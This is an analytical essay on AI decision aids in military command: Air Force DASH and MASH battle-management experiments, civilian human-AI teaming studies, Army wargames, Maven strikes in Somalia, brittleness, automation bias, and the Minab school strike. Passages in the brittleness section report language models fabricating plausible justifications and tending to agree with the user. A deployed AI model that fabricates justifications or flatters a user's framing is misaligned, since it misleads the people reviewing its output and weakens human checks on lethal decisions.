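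The machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. They were about as accurate as people. The Department of War adds that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, though this is a projection, not a test result.

Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 options per problem. If the crew took the problems one after another, it would have three minutes for each. An officer who tried to read every option would have 0.6 seconds for each, so the software or a filter would have to choose which ones the officer saw. If 70 per cent were valid, as in the case just mentioned, about 90 of the 300 would be unusable.

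In DASH 3 in September 2025, seven teams again built the tools, this time with American, Canadian and British operators. The task was to produce courses of action that fitted the commander's intent. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a Navy vessel adrift without power.

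The tools took under a minute to produce plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Judges considered 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent of the human ones. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the programme, also gave the time saving as "up to 90%". A 90 per cent cut from 19 minutes would leave nearly two minutes, so the two speed figures probably describe slightly different comparisons.

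### Was there a team in the comparison?

| | People alone | Machine alone | People using the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, accuracy | No figure published | "On par" with people | No figure published |
| DASH 3, valid plans | 48% | 97% (best tool) | No figure published |
| DASH 3, time per plan | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | No figure published |

The last column, which would show whether a human-machine team decides better, is empty. DASH 2 apparently did measure teams, since the official account describes a comparison between people alone and people with machines. But the account attributes the results to "machines" and "the software", and a reader cannot tell whether anyone edited or rejected the recommendations before the judges scored them. The DASH 3 figures compare software with people. They are evidence that a tool can beat a crew at this task under these conditions,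 but not evidence about human-machine teaming, which the experiment is named for.

One participant's remark suggests what the missing column might have contained. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave the crew a good foundation to build on. If crews improved the drafts, the finished plans were the work of a human-machine team, and the Air Force could score them.

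The 97 per cent also comes from the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent describes typical human work. When a tool is chosen for having the highest score, that score tends to overstate how good the tool is. Suppose seven tools were equally good, each produced valid plans 75 per cent of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each. The top tool would score about 86 per cent on average through luck alone. Luck could not plausibly explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 per cent, but it is a reason to test the top tool again on new problems. The Air Force could also publish the median tool's score, or the best human crew's.

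Ohlund told Breaking Defense about several other differences. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most had experience of air operations but not of electronic warfare or ships, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and performance data they knew. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with guidance and tables of missile and jammer statistics, but people under pressure forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative passages so that its software could process them.

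That preparation was human work that contributed to the "machine" score, and a crew given the same tidy tables might have done better than 48 per cent. In a real operation, somebody would have to prepare the data again whenever it changed. But officers in a real war will also face unfamiliar problems, stress and more documents than they can remember, so the conditions were not simply unfair to people. Software that retains every missile range has a real advantage under that pressure. The experiment was easier than war in at least one respect, because the simulation could not fully include weather and staff had to introduce closed airfields and delays by hand. Ohlund's team said it saw no false outputs, but he said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

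If the 97 per cent figure held up, a person could improve on the tool only by catching the three bad plans in every hundred without rejecting many good ones. Suppose an officer judges nine plans in ten correctly, whether they are good or bad. Out of a hundred plans, the officer would reject nearly all of the bad ones and about ten good ones. This review would lower accuracy, raising the number of wrong calls from three to about ten, but it would also cut the average number of bad plans that go ahead from 3 to 0.3. When the software can offer 300 options, rejecting ten good ones does almost no harm, while carrying out one bad plan can get people killed. A commander might therefore reasonably value the officer's review, even though it would look harmful in an experiment that scored accuracy alone.

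### The 2026 rounds

The Air Force continued the series in May 2026 with the first Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, or MASH, held to evaluate companies' AI tools for battle management. In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026), Ohlund said that analysis was still under way but early trends showed "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed". He also expected human-machine teaming to give commanders many more viable options.

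Another DASH round ended around the start of September. A member of the Space Force led the crew, alongside Air Force battle managers, to test whether people from different services face the same decision problems. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that workload data supported the idea that they do. Elizabeth Frost, who led the round for the Air Force's research laboratory, said that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's attention for other things. Lower workload is a benefit, especially on a long shift, but it could also mean that operators had stopped checking the machine's work, so decision quality needs to be measured as well.

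### What civilian experiments find

Researchers outside the armed forces have often measured people, machines and teams in the same experiments. In a 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They registered their plan in advance and included only experiments that reported scores for people alone, machines alone and teams. Because the tasks were very different, they converted each of the 370 results to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

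On average, the teams did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), which is augmentation, but worse than whichever member, human or machine, was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not achieve complementarity. The hotel reviews showed the same pattern.

The average combines two kinds of task with very different results. When people chose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than their better member (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, teams did better (*g* = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, since there were only 34 results for creation tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In a headquarters, drafting a course of action resembles a creation task, while approving or rejecting a proposed target is a decision task. If the pattern holds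 in military settings, which nobody has shown, software should help a planning staff more than it helps the approving officer.

Whether the people or the software performed better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the software was better, the combination did worse than the software alone (*g* = −0.54). In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer. If that is right, the operators in DASH 3, who were working outside their training, were badly placed to correct the best tool.

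Both findings come from experiments on people such as doctors, students and paid online workers, rather than military staffs at war, and the results varied widely. The review also left out tasks that neither a person nor a machine can do alone. This is a serious omission for military use because no analyst could examine a day's satellite imagery unaided.

Stronger models have not changed the overall pattern so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 review in October 2026 for only generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people without it (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the teams again did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). Removing outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. Because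 the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models in it are probably well behind current ones. Newer models will beat people alone at more tasks, and the 2024 review found that human involvement lowered performance in such cases.

Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. In 2024 only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, too few to draw a conclusion, but the newer analysis links it to gains on both measures. This is a correlation, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. It fits the usual advice to let software calculate fuel and routes while officers decide which risks are acceptable, but fits less well with asking an officer to repeat the software's whole judgement in a few seconds.

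Human-machine teams sometimes decide better than people or machines alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested people, a language model and a conventional optimisation program on deciding how much stock to order. People who saw advice from both the program and the language model scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the other two arrangements, a gain of about 10 per cent. The people in the comparison group also had the optimisation program, so the gain came from adding the language model and a person to a tool that already worked. Military supply officers do similar work, but they are more likely than a shop to face an enemy who tries to distort their demand figures.

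A lack of feedback may explain some of the failures. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 review and found that most experiments gave participants little chance to work out when the AI was reliable. Teams performed somewhat better in studies where people learned how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got this feedback and with losses when they did not. The finding is tentative because few experiments have varied feedback directly.

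This is still discouraging for targeting. An officer who orders too many spare parts finds out within weeks, but an analyst who accepts a wrong label may never learn of the mistake, particularly if the force later records the dead as combatants. Exercises can provide the missing feedback because the organisers know the right answers. That may be a better use of exercises than demonstrating speed again.

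### A staff that trusted the first plan

Wargames at the US Army War College illustrate how a staff can do worse with software than it might have done without it. On 18 July 2025, a team of students on a course for senior Army staffs played a game about the Pacific. They had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the organisers discouraged the team from using Donovan at first because of problems in earlier exercises. The team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

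The machine's plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The team built on it and realised about 30 minutes into play that it would not work. Even then, one member defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to adjust. They call the effect anchoring, in which an early proposal pulls later thinking towards it even after people learn it is flawed.

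In another exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists in training had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the software's first suggestion, so they had not just copied it. But none of them considered Taiwan, and it didn't appear in the software's output either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason abductively, by which they mean drawing an inference about an unprecedented situation, and that no amount of prompting will change this.

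That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The students missed Taiwan too, which doesn't show that people are incapable of abduction. Wilcox and Metcalf do not say whether anyone asked Donovan what the group had overlooked. GPT-4o is also several generations older than GPT-6 Astra, the model that extracts data for *AutoAnalysis*, so its failure in one session is weak evidence of what a current model would raise.

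The anchoring result is more useful because anchoring depends on how people behave, and a stronger model might make it worse. A staff has less reason to question a source that is usually right. But the result comes from one team in one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf give no score for a comparable team without the software. They call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They recommend that planners think about a problem before putting it to the machine. A war college could test this advice cheaply by showing several staffs the same flawed draft, half at the start and half only after they had sketched their own plans, then comparing how long each group took to find the flaw.

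### Somalia before and after Maven

Evidence from real operations is scarcer. Maven's computer-vision models reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, compared the two years before the models arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, and the last row of the table is derived from them.

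| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths accompanied the increase in strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and 19 reflect deadlier ones. The increase in the share of harmful strikes is less certain, because if the underlying counts were about 9 of 64 and 31 of 153, chance alone would produce a gap of that size roughly one time in four.

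A system built to find more targets faster would be expected to increase strikes, but another obvious explanation is that the rules were loosened. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era limits on strikes. Those limits had required commanders to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the change had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of contractors.

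The timing supports this explanation, at least for the start of the rise. Bureau of Investigative Journalism figures, preserved in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, show at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the year before. That year ended in January 2018, so Maven can have been present for only its last few weeks. The figure combines two countries, but it suggests the campaign was already growing quickly. Amnesty also alleged that strikes before Maven arrived, on 16 October and 12 November 2017, killed five Somali civilians.

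The looser rules therefore covered about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. Comparing the nine months from March to December 2017 with the following nine would be fairer, though the numbers would be small.

It is also unclear how much anyone used the software. Special operators disconnected the first models, so Maven may have begun to influence strikes later than its arrival date suggests. Manson reports in her book that the first generation's detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10. The models may have done better in Somalia, because Maven's developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. That may have made it an attractive place to try out software, and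 mistakes there may have drawn less attention.

The civilian casualty counts are disputed. In *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, a US official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Amnesty's conclusions were wrong. But official figures are hardly more reliable. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents showing that US Africa Command had tracked seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command acknowledged no civilian casualties in Somalia for all of 2019.

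These figures do not show whether Maven caused more civilian deaths or made strikes safer, and the investigation does not claim that they do. It calls firm conclusions about AI's role "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Maven's supporters often promise safer strikes, and a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Shabibi found no evidence from Somalia to support this. The software may still have prevented some deaths under rules that would otherwise have led to even more. To find out, an investigator would need to know whether and how Maven contributed to each strike, and then compare strikes made with and without it in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon presumably holds much of that information.

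### Better at what

DASH and the Somalia analysis measure mostly different things. Speed is the easiest quality to measure, and it dominates the Air Force's announcements. Its value depends on what else the staff must do. Ohlund's programme divides the work of producing an executable plan into 13 steps, and DASH 3 tested one of them. If the full process took five hours, cutting that step from 19 minutes to one would save 6 per cent. The total saving would grow only if other steps were shortened too, and some of those may be checks. Using fewer staff, such as a 20-person cell to do the work of a much larger one, also improves efficiency but does not necessarily improve decisions.

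Validity comes closer to measuring decision quality, but it is a minimum standard because it means only that a plan could work. Two valid plans can differ greatly in how many people they put at risk, and a plan can be tactically valid even if it strikes a target that a commander would be wiser to leave alone. The public accounts of DASH do not explain how the judges decided which plans were valid or whether they knew which plans came from machines.

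Unlike speed and validity, civilian harm is a measure of what happened. It is also the hardest of the three to get data on, and for Somalia this has become harder. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025. A fall in the published numbers could now mean either safer strikes or less reporting.

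Commanders use force to achieve a purpose, and a human-machine team might improve on speed, validity and civilian harm without achieving it. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* cites an inspector general's report on the campaign in Somalia, after more than a decade of fighting, that quoted a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the threat from al-Shabaab and the local branch of Islamic State remained "high" despite continued airstrikes. The strikes may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how strong the groups would have been without them. Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by early December, according to DeCamp. So many strikes could mean that US forces are finding more of the enemy or that the enemy keeps replacing its losses, and software that finds targets faster does not help a commander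 tell which.

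## Brittleness and how errors pass through a team

Brittleness is the tendency of a system to fail sharply when conditions differ from those its developers built or tested it for. Conditions in a war will differ from those in an exercise, so a tool's score in an exercise is a poor guide to how it will perform in a war. The planning tool that reached 97 per cent in Las Vegas, for example, had a tidy briefing and a simulated battle to work with.

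Suppose a detection model correctly labels 95 of every 100 vehicles in summer imagery. The five wrong labels are ordinary error, which testing reveals and a staff can plan for. If most of them fall on water tankers, the model is also biased, and that bias is present on any summer day. If snow falls and the number of wrong labels rises from five to 40, the model is brittle. If the enemy parks inflatable launchers in a field and the model labels them as real, the cause of the error is deception. An enemy who learns that the model makes more errors in snow can exploit its brittleness too.

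Brittleness affects other AI models as well as chatbots. David Ware, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, that only generative AI hallucinates but that "all AI models have problems with accuracy and bias". A sharp failure can also be hard to spot on the screen. A detection model's confidence score reflects how closely an image matches patterns from its training, so a snow-covered lorry might still score 0.9. A threshold that a staff chose from summer results would then no longer indicate the accuracy they expect.

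### Where brittleness comes from

The most direct cause is a change of setting, which CSET calls a context shift. Maven's early detection models did badly in unfamiliar terrain for this reason. Developers can retrain a model for snow or jungle once they know a force is going there, and newer vision models were trained on a wider range of scenes. Both help less with changes nobody expected, such as an enemy who starts moving missiles in ambulances.

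Data about combat are also scarce, CSET points out, and data on both sides' forces are skewed by where sensors are, by deception and by social media. Scarcity makes it harder to train a tool and to test it. If a tool makes no mistakes in 100 trials, its true error rate could still be about 3 per cent, because a tool with that error rate would get through 100 trials without a mistake about one time in 20. Simulations can add thousands of cases, but only of the kinds their designers thought of. Wilcox and Metcalf warn that a model trained on simulated wars can learn the wrong lessons if the starting data are bad.

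Software can also work as designed and still be wrong because its inputs are out of date. A building's use may have changed since anyone last checked it, as happened with the school in Minab. Orders go out of date as well. The organisers of the latest DASH round changed the rules of engagement while the scenario was running, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. This is a good test of whether a planning tool detects that a permission has lapsed, but the official account gives no results for it. Better models do little to prevent these errors unless they also get newer information.

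Language models can also generate plausible but false text, and CSET warns that they can fabricate justifications too. Fabricated justifications are particularly bad for a reviewer, who may treat them as evidence. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the DASH series, told Henley that he was still watching for errors from models not trained in military jargon and acronyms.

Wilcox and Metcalf report that in experiments with staff officers of US Army Northern Command, language models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or retain anything beyond their context window, the amount of text they can take in at once. Newer models are better at all three, most of all at calculation, because they can now write and run a short program instead of guessing the answer. They can also use mapping software to measure distances, and they can take in much longer documents. They still fabricate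 information, though less often, especially when they can look it up.

Finally, a language model's answer can change with the wording of the question. If one officer asks for the case for striking a bridge and another asks whether there is any reason to leave it standing, they may get opposite recommendations from the same facts. This happens partly because models tend to agree with the user, and partly because they usually pick among likely words with some randomness. Newer models are more consistent on simple factual questions than on the close judgements commanders most want help with.

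A staff could test for this by wording the same question ten different ways. If the recommendation changes in four of them, it depends too much on the wording. A consistent answer could still be wrong, since a model relying on one outdated record will be wrong all ten times. None of the published DASH accounts describes such a test.

### What the tools got wrong in the Air Force experiments

After the first DASH round in 2025, the Air Force said that machine errors were "on par with human error", according to Breaking Defense. After the second round, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that ran it, said that the tools had produced plans faster than people did but that some of the plans would not have worked.

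His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor, made without accounting for cloud. Cloud can block infrared, so the weapon might never have found its target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle and therefore harder to correct without expertise. An officer would immediately reject a plan to send tanks on an air mission, but could miss the flaw in the infrared plan if nobody considered the weather.

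"Hallucination" seems the wrong word for this, because the tool in Claude's example left out a factor rather than inventing anything. It apparently did so because nobody had built that factor in, and Claude blamed the two-week schedule for the lack of checks. Developers can fix this kind of omission by adding a rule about sensors and cloud, but they cannot write a rule against every false statement a language model might make.

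The published accounts do not explain whether the operators caught the errors while using the tools or evaluators found them afterwards. Claude said only that "they found" plans that fell short. If the operators caught the errors, the human-machine team worked, but if the evaluators did, the team would have sent an aircraft with the wrong weapon.

Ohlund's team saw no false outputs in the third round, but the simulation mostly left out weather, so this is weak evidence that anyone had fixed the fault from the second round. The organisers also did not publish how many outputs they checked.

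The MASH experiment of May 2026 combined several AI tools built by different companies. Each simulation ran three of them as one workflow, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes three functions in sequence. The first recommends actions a force can take against a target, the second ranks the capabilities best suited to each action, and the third adds the supporting forces needed to carry it out.

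Errors can accumulate in a chain like this. If each tool is right 95 per cent of the time, the errors are independent and no tool corrects another, all three will be right only about 86 per cent of the time (0.95³). A mistake at the start is the hardest to see, because if the first tool misidentifies a target, the other two can work perfectly and still produce a coherent plan against the wrong target.

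MASH also gave operators a single interface that looked the same whichever company's software was running behind it. This is convenient, but an operator who has learned that one company's tool fails to account for cloud cover may not know when that tool is in use. The airmen and Space Force members stress-tested the tools' logic and reported its limits to developers sitting behind them, which is about the best way to find faults early. Neither account gives an error rate.

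### Counting the errors that get through

A wrong recommendation does harm only if a person fails to stop it, and a careless reviewer does little harm if the software is never wrong. CSET accordingly advises commanders to assess the people and the machine as a single system. A simple formula shows how the parts combine. Let *N* be the number of recommendations, *e* the machine's error rate and *c* the chance that a person catches an error:

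errors that get through = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a staff receives 100 recommended targets, 5 per cent of which are wrong, and catches 80 per cent of the errors. One wrong target gets through (100 × 0.05 × 0.2). If the same software recommends 1,000 targets, the staff has less time to check each one and catches only half of the errors, so 25 get through (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.5). The software's error rate is the same, but ten times as many recommendations have produced 25 times as many undetected errors.

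To get back to one uncaught error, developers would have to cut the error rate from 5 per cent to 0.2 per cent, or reviewers would have to catch 98 per cent of the errors at ten times the pace. A crew in the MASH experiment had a similar change of pace. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, told Henley that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time, or roughly one every ten minutes. He described the tool's options as accurate, and if they were, the crew lost nothing by moving faster.

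The kind of error matters as well as the number. Suppose half of the 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations are blatant and staff catch 95 per cent of them, while the other half are subtle and staff catch only 20 per cent. About one blatant error and 20 subtle ones get through. If a new version of the software removes every blatant error, the machine's error rate halves, but the number of errors that get through falls only from about 21 to 20.

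Brittleness makes the estimate worse, because *e* and *c* can change together. Imagine ten days with 100 recommendations each. On nine ordinary days, the software is wrong 2 per cent of the time and staff catch 80 per cent of the errors. On the tenth, which is probably the day that matters most, the enemy does something new. The error rate jumps to 32 per cent, and the surprised staff catch only half the errors. The average error rate over the ten days is still 5 per cent, so a headquarters that relied on its usual 80 per cent catch rate would expect ten errors to get through. Nearly 20 would, 16 of them on the last day.

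The formula leaves out good recommendations that reviewers wrongly reject and targets that the software never proposed. It also counts an empty shed and an occupied school as one error each.

### Why the same database is not a second opinion

The catch rate depends on where the reviewer's information comes from. Suppose 20 of the 50 errors come from an out-of-date database and the other 30 are the software's own mistakes. A reviewer who checks each recommendation against that database may catch 80 per cent of the software's mistakes, but will catch none of the errors that come from the database, because the record and the recommendation agree. So 26 errors get through, six from the software and 20 from the database.

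A second, equally good reviewer with the same screen reduces the total to about 21, and a third reduces it to just over 20. More reviewers cannot bring it below 20. If one person instead looked at yesterday's imagery and caught only half of the database errors, the total would fall from 26 to 16. Two people's checks are independent if the two are likely to be wrong in different cases, and giving them separate desks or requiring separate signatures does not ensure this.

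A language model that reviews another model's plan can miss the same errors, because it may have been trained on much of the same text and will usually be given the same documents. It may still catch an arithmetic mistake, but it can't detect that an undated report among those documents is five years old.

### Automation bias and the weakening of the human check

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, into errors of commission and errors of omission. An analyst makes an error of commission by approving a lorry because the software labelled it a launcher, and an error of omission by overlooking a real launcher because the software drew no yellow box around it. Trust in a machine becomes bias only when it goes beyond what the machine's accuracy justifies.

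Over-reliance can come from an organisation's procedures as well as from a user's poor judgement. Kahn and colleagues point out that a headquarters might order its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who obeys is following a bad procedure, and training that analyst to be more sceptical would not fix it.

More accurate software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking feels like wasted effort when the last 200 checks found nothing. This is not a reason for armed forces to want worse software. If the error rate falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent and reviewers go from catching 80 per cent of errors to catching none, no more errors get through than before. The danger is that conditions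 will change and the error rate will jump when nobody is checking any more.

Loss of skill develops more slowly. People learn to find camouflaged vehicles by searching many images and being corrected, so they get less practice if software does the searching. Experienced analysts may lose skill, and new ones may never gain the skill they need to check the software's work. Wilcox and Metcalf expect officers who depend on AI to lose some of their ability to think critically and creatively. That is plausible, but their wargames lasted hours or days, which was too short to measure it.

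A skilled person can also lose situational awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. An officer who builds a plan by hand learns which tanker is late and which airfield is short of fuel, while one who receives a finished plan may know none of this. If the finished plan fails, the officer has to work out the situation before starting to fix the plan. But an officer exhausted by planning everything by hand will not have much situational awareness either.

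In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, after operators accepted automated output that they should have questioned. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in its means of telling friend from enemy, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

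In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own wrong judgement. Their error resembles algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to rely on it, so telling them to be more suspicious of their computer would not have helped.

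### Who over-relies on AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults respond to such advice, with about 1,000 from each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented adults in cities.

Horowitz and Kahn asked participants to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to look. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions said the adviser had either been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested and trained. The researchers randomly varied whether the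 advice was right and recorded whether people changed their answers. In a control condition, people received no advice and could not change their answers.

They also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, those who knew a little would trust it too much, and those who knew a lot would be better balanced. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The results roughly followed this pattern. With advice from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most.

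This is good evidence that background affects how people treat AI advice, but weaker evidence about over-reliance. The curve counts every change of answer, including the changes from wrong to right that a decision aid is meant to produce. People had good reason to want help, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. In a separate analysis of people with low confidence in their own ability, the accuracy of those using the AI's advice rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. That supports the idea that knowledge helps people use advice better as well as less often.

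The downward part of the curve also depends on relatively few people. The statistical model used the background score and its square, which produces a curve with a single bend. Based on the published coefficients, the curve peaks at a score of about 0.42 (1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547)), but three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31. The decline is probably real, because the plain averages peak earlier, near the middle of the sample. Its size among AI experts is much less certain, and only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

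Soldiers may behave differently from the public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

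Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this mistake. For trials with wrong AI advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background and practice scores. The cadets' advantage is still large. But the share of AI errors they would miss could be higher than 8.3 per cent, because a cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to switch, and that error would also get through.

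Kahn and colleagues also report that each group rejected correct AI advice in around 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that training reduced automation bias without reducing algorithm aversion. The 45 per cent figure seems doubtful. Cadets saw AI advice in 516 of the easier trials, and with random assignment it would have been correct in about 258 of them, yet the study recorded 229 rejections. Cadets had got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right, so in many of those 229 trials they probably already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

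The study did not test why the cadets did better. They had more AI knowledge and military training than the public, and they took the survey three years later, when far more people had used chatbots. They were also volunteers earning a small amount of course credit, rather than tired officers on duty. The study's design could not measure errors of omission.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of trials against 4.6 per cent). In this experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, and the cadets had no way to find that out. It is still sensible to ask how well a system has been tested, but an officer who reads a supplier's claim of "extensive testing" may be in the same position as the cadets.

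### People are brittle too

An unaided staff is not a safe alternative, because people also fail sharply when they are tired, frightened or outside their training, as the *Vincennes* crew did. In the third DASH round, the crews were working outside their training and produced valid plans less than half the time.

Wilcox and Metcalf nevertheless contrast "fragile" AI with human command, which they call "antifragile", meaning it improves under disorder. Some staffs do adapt well, but others stick to a failing plan. In Wilcox and Metcalf's own wargame, a team member kept defending the machine's plan after its flaw was obvious. People seem better than AI at noticing that a problem has changed in kind, but they don't always use that advantage.

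Software can also catch errors. At four in the morning, an officer may forget that an infrared weapon needs a clear view, but a simple program can compare every weapon with the forecast every time and would catch the mistake whether a person or a planning tool had made it. In the earlier example, an automatic check that stopped half of the 25 undetected errors would leave about 12. The check would also need to give few false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one good recommendation in ten, staff would face about 95 false alarms among 1,000 recommendations and would soon learn to click past them.

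Human and machine errors differ in how they repeat. Ten tired officers will make mistakes, but probably not the same mistake at the same moment. A flaw in a shared model appears in every headquarters that uses it. In one case from the second DASH round, a single flaw apparently accounted for at least two-thirds of the bad recommendations, judging by the projected gain from fixing it, reported in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Developers can correct such a flaw everywhere at once, which isn't possible with human errors, but only after they find it.

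## Responsibility for a shared decision: the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the lowest count and reports that 120 of the dead were children. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a UN mission's count of 157. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gives at least 175, and *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) gives the highest count. The two lowest counts are also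 the most recent, so some earlier ones may have been too high.

By 11 March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). That finding leaves open which Americans were at fault and how much Maven contributed. Analysts, database managers, reviewers and commanders all had some part in the target's history, and each can blame somebody else.

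### Four kinds of responsibility

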